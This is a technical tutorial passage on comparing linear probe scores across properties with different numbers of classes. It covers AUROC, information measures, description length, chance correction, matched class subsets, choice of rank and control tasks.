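Unlike accuracy, AUROC (the area under the ROC curve) does not depend on the threshold a probe uses to separate two classes. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give 0.5 whatever the label frequencies. Kazei's probe has an AUROC of 0.944, and rescaling so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1 gives $2 \times 0.944 - 1$, or 0.89. This is well above its adjusted balanced accuracy of 0.75, but the two numbers do not belong on one scale because ranking pairs of examples is a different task from labelling single ones.

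*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) uses AUROC for one probe and balanced accuracy for another. The study probed a language model that had to decide whether to speak up in a group conversation. Speaking up was right in only about 13% of cases, so a probe that always answered "stay silent" would have been 87% accurate, and Mendi and Bent therefore used AUROC for this decision. The probe reached 0.664 before the model had written out any reasoning, barely above the 0.631 of a classifier that saw only the text, and 0.976 afterward. A second probe had to tell which of five kinds of contribution the conversation needed, and for this they used balanced accuracy, with chance at 0.20. This information was clearest before the reasoning and then faded. Comparing the two probes' scores directly would require a common scale, but Mendi and Bent compare when each kind of information is clearest, which does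 not.

There are two common ways to extend AUROC to many classes. The first calculates it for each class against all the others and averages the results. Chance stays at 0.5 for any $K$, but distant classes are easy negatives and raise the score. In the earlier example of eleven classes crowded onto a short line, the best eleven-way accuracy was 23.5%, but the class at one end has an AUROC of 0.88 against the other ten because most of them are far away.

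The second takes the examples from one pair of classes at a time, ranks them by the difference between the two class scores, and averages the resulting AUROC over all pairs. This comes closest to removing competition, since an example cannot be assigned to a third class. In the earlier example with equally distant classes, the pairwise AUROC is 0.998 with both two and eleven classes, although accuracy fell by 11 points. On the crowded line, it falls from 0.998 to 0.82 because many of the 55 pairs are now close together.

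Pairwise AUROC is therefore insensitive to the number of competing classes but not to crowding. It is also a poor guide to how well the probe can choose among all eleven classes, since the probe with a pairwise AUROC of 0.82 has an accuracy of 23.5%. Some software ranks the examples in each pair of classes by the softmax probability of one class. That probability depends on all $K$ scores, so the other classes can affect the ranking.

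### Information in bits

Another approach is to measure how much a probe's answer reduces uncertainty about the label. The uncertainty is the label entropy, $H(Y) = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, where $p_k$ is the share of examples with label $k$. For $K$ equally common classes it is $\log_2 K$ bits. The information in the answer $\hat Y$ is the entropy that it removes:

$$I(Y;\hat Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid \hat Y).$$

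Suppose the classes are equally common and the errors fall evenly on the wrong classes. Given the probe's answer, the true label matches it with probability $a$ and is each of the other $K-1$ labels with probability $(1-a)/(K-1)$. The information is then

$$I = \log_2 K - h(a) - (1-a)\log_2(K-1),$$

where $h(a) = -a\log_2 a - (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$ is the uncertainty about whether the answer is right, and the last term is the uncertainty about which other label is correct if it is wrong.

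The formula gives $1 - 0.47 - 0 = 0.53$ bits for 90% accuracy with two classes, and $3.32 - 1 - 1.58 = 0.74$ bits for 50% accuracy with ten. These are 53% and 22% of the label entropy, respectively.

| Score | 90% on 2 classes | 50% on 10 classes | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from chance | 40 points | 40 points | tie |
| Ratio to chance | 1.8 | 5.0 | ten classes |
| Chance-corrected accuracy | 0.80 | 0.44 | two classes |
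| Information | 0.53 bits | 0.74 bits | ten classes |
| Share of label entropy | 53% | 22% | two classes |

A researcher could use this table to defend any ranking of the two properties. The tie in the first row is a coincidence of the class counts chosen. In the $9/(k+8)$ example, the difference between accuracy and chance shrinks to 7 points with a hundred classes.

Information also depends on which classes the probe confuses. Suppose the ten classes form five pairs, and the probe always finds the right pair but guesses within it. Its accuracy is still 50%, but only one bit of uncertainty remains, so its answer carries 2.32 bits, or 70% of the label entropy. The ten-class probe now beats the two-class probe on both information scores. Calculating the information therefore requires the whole confusion matrix, not just the published accuracy.

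The tense and topic probes that opened the discussion have accuracies of 75% and 45%. With evenly spread errors, their answers carry 0.19 and 0.64 bits of information about the label. These amounts are 19% and 18% of the label entropy, which are nearly equal, although chance-corrected accuracy puts tense clearly ahead. Kazei's matrix gives 0.38 of 0.84 bits, or 46%.

Estimates of information from small test sets are too high, and the excess grows with the class count. If a probe's answers are independent of the labels and use all $K$ classes, the observed frequencies still suggest about

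$$\frac{(K-1)^2}{2n\ln 2}$$

bits of information on $n$ test items. With 200 items, this is 0.004 bits for two classes but about 0.3 bits for ten. Subtracting the average from shuffled labels removes most of this excess.

The probe's answers also don't show how confident it was. To account for confidence, a researcher can subtract the average of $-\log_2 p(y \mid h)$ on held-out examples from the label entropy, where $p(y \mid h)$ is the probability the probe gave to the correct label. The result is higher when the probe gives the correct labels more probability, and it can fall below zero if the probe is often confident and wrong.

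### Description length

Two probes can reach the same final accuracy even if one needed far more training examples. Description-length probing, which Voita and Titov introduced in 2020, accounts for this difference. In its setup, a sender has the activations and labels of $n$ examples, a receiver has only the activations, and the sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. Without a probe, the sender uses a reference code, which takes $\log_2 K$ bits per label for $K$ classes, or $n\log_2 K$ bits in total.

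With a probe, the sender proceeds in steps:

1. Send the first $n_1$ labels with the reference code.
2. Let both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Encode the next batch of labels with the probe's probabilities, at a cost of $-\log_2 p(y \mid h)$ bits per label.
4. Add that batch to the training data, and repeat until all the labels have arrived.

The total length is

$$L = n_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=n_1+1}^{n}\log_2 p_i(y_i \mid h_i),$$

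where $p_i$ comes from the probe trained before label $i$ was sent. A property that the probe picks up from few examples gives a short code, because only the early batches are expensive.

This version is the online or prequential code. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) contrasts it with the variational code, which adds the length of the description of the probe's weights to the length of the encoded labels. Citing Blier and Ollivier, it says that variational code lengths are often loose, while prequential ones are tighter and agree better with how well a model generalises. The prequential code never transmits the probe, so it needs no separate penalty for complexity. But its length depends on the learning algorithm, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out, so a fair comparison requires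 training both probes with the same method and batch sizes.

Codelengths are usually summarized by the compression ratio, $n\log_2 K / L$. Suppose 1,000 tense labels take 400 bits with a probe and 1,000 topic labels take 1,730, while the reference codes take 1,000 and 3,459 bits. The tense probe has the higher compression ratio, 2.5 against 2.0, but the topic probe saves more bits, 1,729 against 600. As with the information scores, the absolute and relative measures rank the probes differently.

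Dividing by $\log_2 K$ adjusts for the bits needed to name one of $K$ labels, but not for the extra bits used while the probe learns to tell them apart. An eleven-class softmax probe has to learn ten differences between weight vectors, while a two-class probe has to learn one. With the same number of examples, the eleven-class probe will therefore usually encode more of the labels while its predictions are still poor. Uneven label frequencies also inflate compression, because the reference code does not account for them. On Kazei's refusals and wrong answers, a code based only on label frequencies needs 0.84 bits per label, so a probe that had learned only those frequencies would still reach a compression of about 1.2. Replacing $\log_2 K$ with the label entropy removes this advantage.

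### A correction across 2, 6 and 11 classes

*Refit the Probe* used chance correction to answer an objection about class counts. It trained small four-layer networks of five architectures on three tasks. In Parity, the network tracks whether it has read an odd or even number of ones (two classes). In S₃, it tracks the current ordering of three objects (six classes). In Dyck-2, it tracks how deeply brackets are nested, from 0 to 10 (eleven classes). Linear probes read the tracked state at every layer.

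The layer profiles differed between tasks. On Parity and S₃, most networks became fully readable only at the last layer. On Dyck-2, the transformer was already near its maximum at the first layer, and the others caught up within a layer or two. A sceptic could object that probes with 2, 6 and 11 classes have different accuracy scales and that this produced the contrast. The study therefore corrected the scores for chance, with $c$ at 1/2, 1/6 and 1/11. These are the means over four training runs (seeds):

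| Architecture | Parity, first layer | Parity, third layer | S₃, first layer | S₃, third layer | Dyck-2, first layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.106 | 0.659 | 0.181 | 0.455 | 0.993 |
| Mamba | 0.107 | 0.454 | 0.166 | 0.555 | 0.811 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.114 | 0.431 | 0.178 | 0.442 | 0.829 |
| LSTM | 0.100 | 0.203 | 0.139 | 0.263 | 0.732 |
| GRU | 0.428 | 0.819 | 0.243 | 0.841 | 0.942 |

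By the third layer every architecture scored 1.000 on Dyck-2, and by the fourth all scored at least 0.91 on the other two tasks. *Refit the Probe* concludes, with some reservations about the spread between seeds, that the contrast is not an artefact of class counts. The transformer's third-layer scores on Parity ranged from 0.266 to 0.951. The GRU's first-layer mean on Parity is high because one seed already had a perfect score there, while the other three scored between 0.21 and 0.25.

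The correction itself is weak evidence for that conclusion. Within one label set, it cannot change the order of the layers or the shape of a profile. It does make comparisons of score levels between tasks fairer, but the direction of the difference between tasks is more persuasive than the fact that it remains after correction. Competition and crowding normally lower scores on tasks with many classes. They cannot explain the gap in the first layer, where the eleven-class task scores far above the two-class task for every architecture. A likelier reason is that nesting depth equals the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets, which a linear probe can read from any layer that keeps both counts.

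The chance level of 1/11 (0.091) for Dyck-2 is too low, however. The position-based baselines from the study's control probes are 0.5000 for Parity, 0.1771 for S₃ and 0.2423 for Dyck-2. The first two almost equal $1/K$, but the third is well above it. The controls use three model seeds instead of four, but the tasks appear to be the same. The study also trains networks to predict the type of the most recent unclosed bracket, but guessing between the two types would score about 0.5, so 0.2423 must refer to depth.

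To replace a chance level $c$ with a stricter one $c'$, we can convert the corrected score $s$ directly:

$$s' = 1 - (1-s)\,\frac{1-c}{1-c'}.$$

For the LSTM's first layer on Dyck-2, this gives

$$1 - 0.268 \times \frac{0.909}{0.758} = 0.68,$$

down from 0.732. The Parity score stays at 0.100 and the S₃ score falls from 0.139 to 0.13. The stricter baseline therefore lowers the Dyck-2 score noticeably but leaves the contrast in place.

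### Which score for which question

| Question | Suitable score | What still affects it |
|---|---|---|
| How many of a guesser's errors does the probe remove? | Chance-corrected accuracy, with the strongest guesser that fits the claim | Competition and crowding |
| How well does it recognise each class, common or rare? | Adjusted balanced accuracy | Competition, crowding and noisy estimates for rare classes |
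| How well do its scores separate two classes, wherever the threshold lies? | AUROC, averaged over pairs if there are more than two classes | Crowding |
| How much does its answer tell us about the label? | Information in bits | A ceiling of $\log_2 K$, and small test sets |
| How much of the uncertainty about the label does it remove? | Share of label entropy | Competition, crowding and small test sets |
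| How quickly can a probe learn the property? | Description length, relative to label entropy | The number of weights to learn and the training method |

The difference from chance is easy to read and works well when both probes have the same labels, as in a comparison of layers. The ratio is a poor choice for ranking properties because its maximum rises in proportion to the class count. Kappa is most useful for checking whether two sets of labels agree, as Kazei does in reporting a kappa of 0.78 between two automatic graders of the model's answers. Its disadvantage as a probe score is that two probes tested on the same examples can have different chance levels.

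No formula that uses only accuracy and class count can remove the effect of adding competing classes. The two probes in the discussion of the theorem both scored 90% with two classes but 39% and 57% with ten, so a formula that correctly converted one ten-class score to a two-class score would get the other wrong.

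## Designing the comparison so that class counts match

A researcher can measure two-class accuracy directly instead of converting it from an eleven-class accuracy. To do this, the researcher changes the tasks before scoring so that both probes choose among the same number of labels. The researcher can draw smaller sets of classes, test every pair, merge classes into groups or ask about one class at a time.

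### Drawing smaller sets of classes

Suppose one property has $K$ classes and the other has only $k$. Class subsampling cuts the first down to the size of the second:

1. Draw $k$ of the $K$ classes at random and keep only their examples.
2. Use the same number of training and test examples per class for both properties.
3. Train a new probe on the $k$ classes, repeating every step that uses labels, such as the choice of directions.
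4. Score the probe on held-out examples.
5. Repeat for many draws, or for every possible subset, and report the mean and the spread.

Eleven topics form only 55 pairs and 462 sets of five, so a researcher with a fast linear probe can often test them all. The mean score over sets of $k$ topics from this list estimates how well a probe separates the topics in a typical set of that size.

The spread across subsets is not a standard error, because the subsets share classes. Each topic appears in ten of the 55 pairs, so one unusual topic shifts ten results. The spread is more useful for seeing how the smaller property compares with the subsets. If tense scores 75% and 40 of the 55 topic pairs score higher, tense is harder to read than most pairs of topics. Tense has only one pair of classes, so it has no spread across classes.

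A single convenient subset can give very different results. *Extremely Fast and Compact Binary Graph Representations via Randomized Operator Sketching* (2026) classifies the nodes of a graph from short binary codes. For a two-way test, it keeps only the two most frequent classes, and accuracy rises from 62.10% on the full task to 83.57%. Part of the rise comes from having fewer classes to choose from, but frequent classes may also be easier to learn. Separating the two causes would require testing other pairs of classes.

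Near-synonyms cause the opposite problem. If a list of eleven topics includes both "finance" and "economics", 18% of the possible five-topic sets contain both, and a researcher who draws only one set may get one of these. Averaging over many draws gives such sets their proper weight, but it doesn't correct for a poor choice of topics. If all eleven topics are branches of law, the average will be low however many sets the researcher draws, so the result applies to that list and not to topics in general.

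### When retraining is unnecessary

Zheng and colleagues show that one run on all $K$ classes is enough to calculate a probe's average accuracy over every subset of those classes, provided that each class's score does not depend on which other classes are in the set. Their method uses the rank of the true class among the scores (not the rank of a subspace). This rank is easiest to find by counting the competitors that the true class outscores.

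With five classes, the true class of each test item has four competitors. If it outscores only three of them, the probe labels the item correctly in three of the four two-class subsets that contain the true class, so the item counts as 3/4 correct. A three-class subset that contains the true class also includes two competitors. Three of the six possible pairs exclude the competitor that outscores the true class, so the item counts as 1/2 correct.

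| Competitors outscored (of 4) | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes | 5 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In general, let $w_i$ be the number of competitors that the true class of item $i$ outscores. With $n$ test items, equally many from each class, the average accuracy over all subsets of size $k$ is

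$$\bar A_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\binom{w_i}{k-1}}{\binom{K-1}{k-1}}.$$

The denominator counts the ways to choose $k-1$ competitors, and the numerator counts the choices that the true class beats. (This is the moment theorem applied to a finite list of classes.) Suppose a test has ten items, of which six outscore all four competitors, two outscore three, one outscores two and one outscores one. Five-class accuracy is 60%. Two-class accuracy is

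$$\frac{6 + 2\cdot\tfrac34 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14}{10} = 82.5\%,$$

and the same calculation gives 72% for three classes and 65% for four.

A nearest-mean probe meets the requirement if it uses ordinary distance. If it first rescales the directions by a noise estimate pooled over all classes, removing a class changes the scores of the others, so the shortcut is only approximate.

A softmax probe needs retraining when classes are removed. In an eleven-topic probe, the weights for "sport" and "music" also have to separate both topics from the nine others, so deleting the other nine scores leaves a boundary that training did not optimise for this pair. A new two-class probe can use whichever direction best separates the two. The difference between the probes may be largest at low rank, where the eleven-topic probe has only a few learned directions to separate all 55 pairs of topics.

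*Pairwise coupling of convolutional neural networks for better explicability of classification systems* (2019) uses images of clothing to compare separate small networks, each trained on one pair of classes, with a single multiclass network restricted to the same pairs. The larger pairwise networks did better than the restricted network, while the smallest did worse. These are whole networks with varying architectures, so we can't use the result to predict the size or direction of the difference for a probe, but it does show that researchers can't assume retrained and restricted scores will agree.

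### Testing every pair

With $k = 2$, there are only $K(K-1)/2$ subsets, so the researcher can replace random draws with a complete list:

1. List every pair of classes.
2. Train and test a two-way probe on each pair, with equal numbers of examples from both classes.
3. Average the accuracies, and keep the table of individual pairs.
4. Shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure to find the average expected by chance.

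*Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits* applies this design to recordings of brain activity. It trains linear classifiers to distinguish each of the six possible pairs of four kinds of gaze event, averages the six accuracies and compares the average with results from shuffled labels.

The average over pairs measures how well a linear rule separates two typical classes, but easy pairs can dominate it. *Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026) analyses a similar problem in decoding mental images from brain activity, building on a derivation in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024). It considers a decoder that recovers only an image's category. When choosing between two images, this decoder is always right if their categories differ and right half the time if they match. With many images, its average accuracy is 75% for two categories,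 90% for five and 95% for ten.

The same reasoning applies to classes. Suppose $K$ classes form $g$ equal groups. The share of pairs that lie within a group is

$$\pi = \frac{K/g - 1}{K - 1},$$

and a probe that separates the groups with accuracy $q$ but guesses within them has an average pairwise accuracy of $0.5\pi + q(1-\pi)$. Take the earlier probe that sorts ten classes into the right groups of two but guesses within them. Only five of the 45 pairs lie within a group, so its average pairwise accuracy is 94%, although its ten-way accuracy is 50%.

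Zhang and colleagues recommend hard comparisons within a category wherever the data allow them. For a probe, this means reporting pairs of classes within the same group separately from pairs in different groups. Difficult pairs often fall within the same group. In the clothing study, only six pairs differed noticeably between architectures, and four of them involved shirts.

The table of pairs also helps to interpret an above-chance score on all $K$ classes. Bleakley and Ramdas build a $K$-class rule by choosing a pair of classes at random and applying a two-class rule to it. The true class is in the chosen pair with probability $2/K$, so the accuracy is $2/K$ times the average pairwise accuracy. If one pair is separable and all others are at chance, the accuracy exceeds $1/K$. With eleven classes and one perfectly separable pair, it is only 9.26%, compared with 9.09% at chance, but a large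 enough test set could make the difference statistically significant.

### Merging classes into groups

Merging keeps all the examples but gives them coarser labels. For instance, a researcher could turn eleven topics into "arts" and "sciences" to compare them with two tenses:

1. Choose the groups from the meaning of the labels before seeing any probe results.
2. Take the same number of examples from each group, spread evenly over its classes.
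3. Train a probe on the group labels.
4. Repeat with other groupings of the same sizes to see how much the choice matters.

A merged task tests whether the activations separate the groups, which can be much easier or harder than telling individual classes apart. In the earlier example of eleven classes crowded onto a short line, the best eleven-way accuracy was 23.5%. If the researcher merges the five lowest classes into one group and the six highest into another, a linear probe scores about 82%. If the researcher instead assigns classes to the two groups alternately along the line, the probe can do no better than the 55% it would get by always naming the larger group. Neither figure shows how well the probe would separate two typical classes.

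Coarse and fine labels can both be worth probing if the report presents their results separately. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) does this for image networks, with one set of linear probes for 300 classes and another for the division into animals and objects.

A researcher can average over all possible merges rather than rely on one arbitrary choice. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* studies eight experimental conditions, which correspond to the corners of a cube. It decodes all 35 divisions into two groups of four and averages the scores, a measure called shattering dimensionality. A high average means that a linear rule can decode almost any grouping of the conditions, including groupings with no obvious meaning. This is a stronger claim than saying that the activations encode one particular distinction.

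Arbitrary merges are especially misleading in small subspaces. *Fundamental limits of distributed multiclass classification from simple binary decisions* (2026) finds that random groupings of $K$ classes are very unlikely to be linearly separable in fewer than about $(K-1)/2$ dimensions. In its simulations with 32 classes, a classifier built from random groupings almost always failed below 16 dimensions. For eleven class means in general position, a linear boundary can produce about 5% of all possible two-group divisions in two dimensions, 62% in five and 100% in ten. Two tenses remain separable in principle unless the projection maps them to the same point. Merging therefore removes the difference in $K$ but leaves much of the crowding.

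### One class against the rest

Splitting both properties into yes-or-no questions gives every probe two labels. To compare these probes, the researcher also has to equalise the share of "yes" answers:

1. Take one class as positive and all other classes of the same property as negative.
2. Fix the share of positives at the same value for both properties, for example one half.
3. Spread the negatives evenly over the other classes.
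4. Train a two-way probe, and repeat for every class.
5. Average the scores within each property and also report them class by class.

If "sport" has 1,000 positive examples, we match them with 1,000 negatives, 100 from each of the ten other topics. For "past", the negatives are 1,000 present-tense sentences. Without this balancing, 91% of the topic examples would be negative, compared with 50% of the tense examples.

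Instead of discarding negatives, a researcher can weight the training errors so that positives and negatives count equally. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) found that weighting the loss worked better for linear probes than changing how often each example was sampled. The test score also needs to be balanced, either by testing on equal numbers of positives and negatives or by using balanced accuracy.

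This design suits claims about recognising a particular class, such as whether a layer distinguishes sport from the other topics. The negatives are a single class for tense but a mixture of ten for topic, so topic scores also depend on where the positive class lies among the others. On the crowded line, with equal shares of positives and negatives, the class at one end scores about 81% and the class in the middle about 57%, even though the classes are evenly spaced and equally noisy.

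Sarfati and colleagues tried both one-against-the-rest and softmax probes on language-model activations. They used a softmax probe because they found the one-against-the-rest probes less efficient at separating a class from all the others. For properties whose values lie on a scale, all pairs or small subsets of classes usually work better.

### Other quantities that change with the class count

When the training set is a fixed size, a property with more classes has fewer examples per class. With 2,000 training examples, a two-class property has 1,000 per class and an eleven-class property has about 182. Giving both properties the same number of examples per class makes their totals unequal. In the table below, the free weights include the constants. There are $(K-1)(r+1)$ of them rather than $K(r+1)$, because only differences between classes affect a softmax probe's output.

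| What the researcher fixes | K | Examples per class | Total | Examples per free weight at rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total of about 2,000 | 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 182 |
| | 11 | 182 | 2,002 | 18 |
| 182 per class | 2 | 182 | 364 | 33 |
| | 11 | 182 | 2,002 | 18 |
| 1,000 per class | 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 182 |
| | 11 | 1,000 | 11,000 | 100 |

With a fixed total, the two-class probe has ten times as many examples per free weight. With a fixed number per class, it has less than twice as many. The researcher should therefore fix the number per class when asking how well the activations separate the classes. A fixed total is appropriate when the question is how much a probe can learn from a given labelling budget. Once both properties have the same number of classes, both quantities can match, which is a strong reason to equalise $K$ first. (After merging, equal groups can still contain unequal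 numbers per original class, because one group of 1,000 examples may cover five topics and another only one tense.)

Standard datasets often differ in both the number of classes and the number of examples per class. According to *On the data requirements of probing*, several two-class tasks in the SentEval collection have 120,000 examples per class, while its six-class sentence-length task has 12,000. The paper therefore uses subsets with a fixed number of training examples per class, from 128 up to 32,768 where there is enough data.

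It also proposes a way to choose the sample size for comparing two networks or two probes on one task. The researcher runs a pilot, halves the difference in accuracy and looks up how many examples a theoretical bound requires for that margin. For 4,096-dimensional activations and a margin of 0.05, this gives about 40,000 examples. However, the calculation miscounts the possible probes. It multiplies the number of weights by the $2^{32}$ values each can take, instead of raising $2^{32}$ to the power of the number of weights. With the correct count, the bound exceeds 1 even at 65,536 examples, so it guarantees nothing. The recommended sizes gave good statistical power in the study's experiments, so they can serve as a rough guide. A learning curve is a more direct check. If the gap between two properties is still shrinking when the researcher doubles the examples per class, the dataset is too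 small.

Label frequencies can distort a comparison even when the number of classes is fixed. *Implicit Behavioral Decoding from Next-Step Spike Forecasts at Population Scale* (2026) decodes 16 combinations of visual contrast from neural activity, and 26% of the trials have no stimulus. A forecasting model appeared to improve accuracy by about 3 points over simple spike counts. The gain was 1.9 points in balanced accuracy, which weights classes equally, because much of the original gain came from recognising trials without a stimulus. Designs that subsample or merge classes need the same check, because each subset inherits the frequencies of its classes unless the researcher balances them.

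A penalty on large weights that suits 1,000 examples per class may be too weak for 182, and probes with more classes have more weights to penalize. Using the same penalty for every probe can therefore favor some probes over others. It is fairer to tune the penalty separately for each property, class count and rank, using the same candidate values and selection rule each time.

### Choosing the rank

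Giving both probes the same rank makes sense when the claim concerns one particular subspace, or when the aim is to compare ways of selecting directions. For example, *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) selects principal components by how well a deception probe transfers to new data, then compares them with the same number of highest-variance components. But when two properties have different numbers of classes, equal rank favours the one with fewer classes.

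Setting the rank to $K-1$, the most dimensions that the class means can span, may not compensate for the difference in class counts. The classes may need fewer dimensions, and the extra directions also contain more of everything else in the activations.

The extra dimensions can account for much of a score. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reverses the usual probe and predicts a speech model's activations from known features. The features describing words kept on average 57% of their contribution when they were cut to 25 dimensions to match a block of acoustic features, and 29% when they were cut to ten.

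Tying the number of dimensions to the number of classes can create a false effect of class count. *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling* (2026) compares classifiers for text embeddings that learn from very few examples. Its first version confined one method to the directions left after removing the $L-1$ directions that separate the means of $L$ classes. The restricted method trailed a comparable one by 0.038 on datasets with few classes and by 0.007 on those with many, so the restriction seemed to matter most when there were few classes. A corrected method without the restriction led by 0.012 with few classes and by 0.073 with many, so the gap was now larger when there were many classes.

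Testing several ranks (numbers of dimensions) avoids having to justify a single one. *Distinct manifold encoding of navigational information in the subiculum and hippocampus* decodes a rat's position from two brain regions using three, five, seven and nine dimensions, with equal numbers of neurons. Accuracy rose with the number of dimensions and levelled off at about five. The subiculum scored higher than the hippocampal region CA1 at all four ranks, so which region scored higher did not depend on the rank chosen.

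### A grid over class count and rank

For two properties with different class counts, the best design is usually a grid that varies both $k$ and $r$:

1. Choose several class counts, including the largest that both properties allow, and several ranks.
2. Choose the directions by the same method for both properties.
3. For each combination, draw many class subsets, with the same number of examples per class everywhere.
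4. Train a new probe for each subset, tuning its penalty in the same way.
5. Record the mean and the spread, and compare the properties only where $k$ and $r$ are both equal.

The following figures are invented. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer encodes a sentence's tone (five labels) more clearly than its topic (eleven labels). The probes use the first $r$ principal components, all classes are equally common, and each figure is the mean accuracy over subsets.

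| Rank | Tone, k = 2 | Topic, k = 2 | Tone, k = 5 | Topic, k = 5 | Topic, k = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 70% | 38% | 38% | 21% |
| 4 | 80% | 81% | 53% | 52% | 34% |
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 73% | 72% | 56% |

With all labels in use and ten dimensions for both, tone leads by 73% to 56%. Tone still leads after correction for chance, by 0.66 to 0.52. Setting each rank to $K-1$ also seems fair, but it gives tone four dimensions and topic ten, and topic then leads by 56% to 53%.

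When the class counts match, the two properties score within one point of each other at every rank, whether there are five classes or two. Suppose also that, at rank 10, scores for the five-topic sets range from 61% to 83%. Tone's 73% is then an ordinary score for a set of five topics, and the original 17-point lead comes from the six additional topics.

If tone had stayed ahead in every matched cell, by more than the spread between topic subsets, that would be good evidence that a linear probe reads tone more easily than a typical set of topics. If tone led at rank 2 and topic at rank 10, neither property would be easier to read overall. Such a crossover could mean that the high-variance directions separate tones well but topics only coarsely. The table of pairs would help to test this explanation, because if it is right, most of the accuracy lost at rank 2 should come from pairs of similar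 topics.

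## Control labels, untrained networks and random subspaces

Matching the class count and the rank makes two accuracies comparable, but it does not show where the accuracy comes from. A probe may have memorised which label goes with which word. It may be reading structure that an untrained network would also have, or its score may depend mainly on how many dimensions it reads. A chance level cannot reveal any of this, because a guesser never trains on activations. Each of the following controls changes one part of the experiment and keeps the rest:

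| Control | What the researcher replaces | What it tests for |
|---|---|---|
| Control task | the real labels, with arbitrary ones | memorisation by the probe |
| Untrained network | the trained weights, with random ones | structure present without training |
| Matched random subspace | the chosen directions, with random ones | the effect of rank alone |

### A random label for every word

The control task comes from Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their real task was to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control, they randomly assigned one of the same 45 tags to each distinct word. If "cat" was given the tag for past-tense verbs, every "cat" in the training and test data had that tag. They drew the tags in proportion to their frequency in real text, so the two tasks had similar label frequencies as well as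 the same number of classes.

Nothing about grammar helps with the control task. The probe has to recognise the word from its activation and recall its arbitrary tag. If a share $s$ of the test words also occurs in the training data, and guessing is right with probability $c$ on the others, the highest accuracy to expect is

$$s + (1-s)c.$$

With $s = 0.95$ and $c = 0.10$, that is 95.5%, while $1/K$ is 2.2%. Control accuracy can far exceed $1/K$ because words recur and a probe can usually identify the current word from the activations.

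Even a linear probe can memorise arbitrary labels for many words. If each word had a fixed activation and these activations were in general position, a linear probe reading 1,000 dimensions could fit any labelling of 1,001 words, however many classes there were. A probe confined to ten fixed dimensions could do this for only 11 words.

Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. These are some of their results for the first layer of the language model ELMo:

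| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, default settings | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All four probes are about equally accurate on the real tags, but they differ by almost 29 points on the arbitrary ones. The large nonlinear probe could have reached most of its 97.3% by memorising words. The control does not prove that it did, because a probe that can memorise may still learn a general rule when one exists.

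Smaller hidden layers, heavier penalties on large weights and fewer training sentences could all raise selectivity on part of speech with little loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off some of the probe's inputs during training, did not do so reliably for the nonlinear probes.

Using the same label set does not guarantee equal difficulty. In a second task, the probe had to find the word that a given word grammatically depends on, so every word in the sentence was a possible answer. The control gave each word type one of three rules: point to itself, to the first word or to the last word. A nonlinear probe scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control. The three rules may be easier to learn than grammar, so the negative selectivity does not show that ELMo lacks this grammatical information.

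### Selectivity across class counts and layers

Selectivity is the difference between two accuracies, so its maximum depends on the number of classes. With two equally common classes, a control probe should score at least 50%, which limits selectivity to about 50 points. With 45 classes, the limit can be near 98. A selectivity of 40 for a two-class tense probe therefore can't be compared directly with a selectivity of 50 for a 45-class topic probe.

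One remedy is to use control accuracy as $c$ in the formula for chance-corrected accuracy. The default linear probe then scores $26.0/28.8 = 0.90$ and the large nonlinear probe $4.5/7.2 = 0.63$. The corrected score has the same maximum for every task, but it is no longer the share of a guesser's errors that the probe removes, because the control probe predicts different labels.

The choice of scale matters even within one label set. A linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0. Subtracting control accuracy can reverse the layers' order because control accuracy, unlike a chance level, changes from layer to layer. On the rescaled measure, both layers score 0.90.

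### Control accuracy also depends on the network

Hewitt and Liang describe control tasks as learnable only by the probe itself. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, challenge the idea that control accuracy therefore measures only the probe. They read part of speech from the language model GPT-2 using a linear probe, a nonlinear probe and a trained prefix, which is a set of vectors placed before the text to make GPT-2 itself produce the label. They repeated the comparison on a GPT-2 with random weights.

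| Network | Method | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Prefix | 94.28% | 74.48% | 19.80 |
| Trained | Nonlinear probe | 94.01% | 69.58% | 24.43 |
| Trained | Linear probe | 89.56% | 48.75% | 40.81 |
| Untrained | Prefix | 13.14% | 7.66% | 5.48 |
| Untrained | Nonlinear probe | 47.89% | 45.71% | 2.18 |
| Untrained | Linear probe | 38.84% | 35.76% | 3.08 |

Control accuracy depends on the network as well as the probe. Changing the network lowered it by 13 points for the linear probe, 24 for the nonlinear probe and 67 for the prefix.

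The two controls also lead to different conclusions about which method learns least on its own. The prefix has the lowest selectivity on the trained network, which suggests that it memorises the most. On the untrained network, however, it barely beats the majority baseline of 12.58%, while the other two methods score far above that baseline. Li and colleagues treat the untrained-network result as better evidence.

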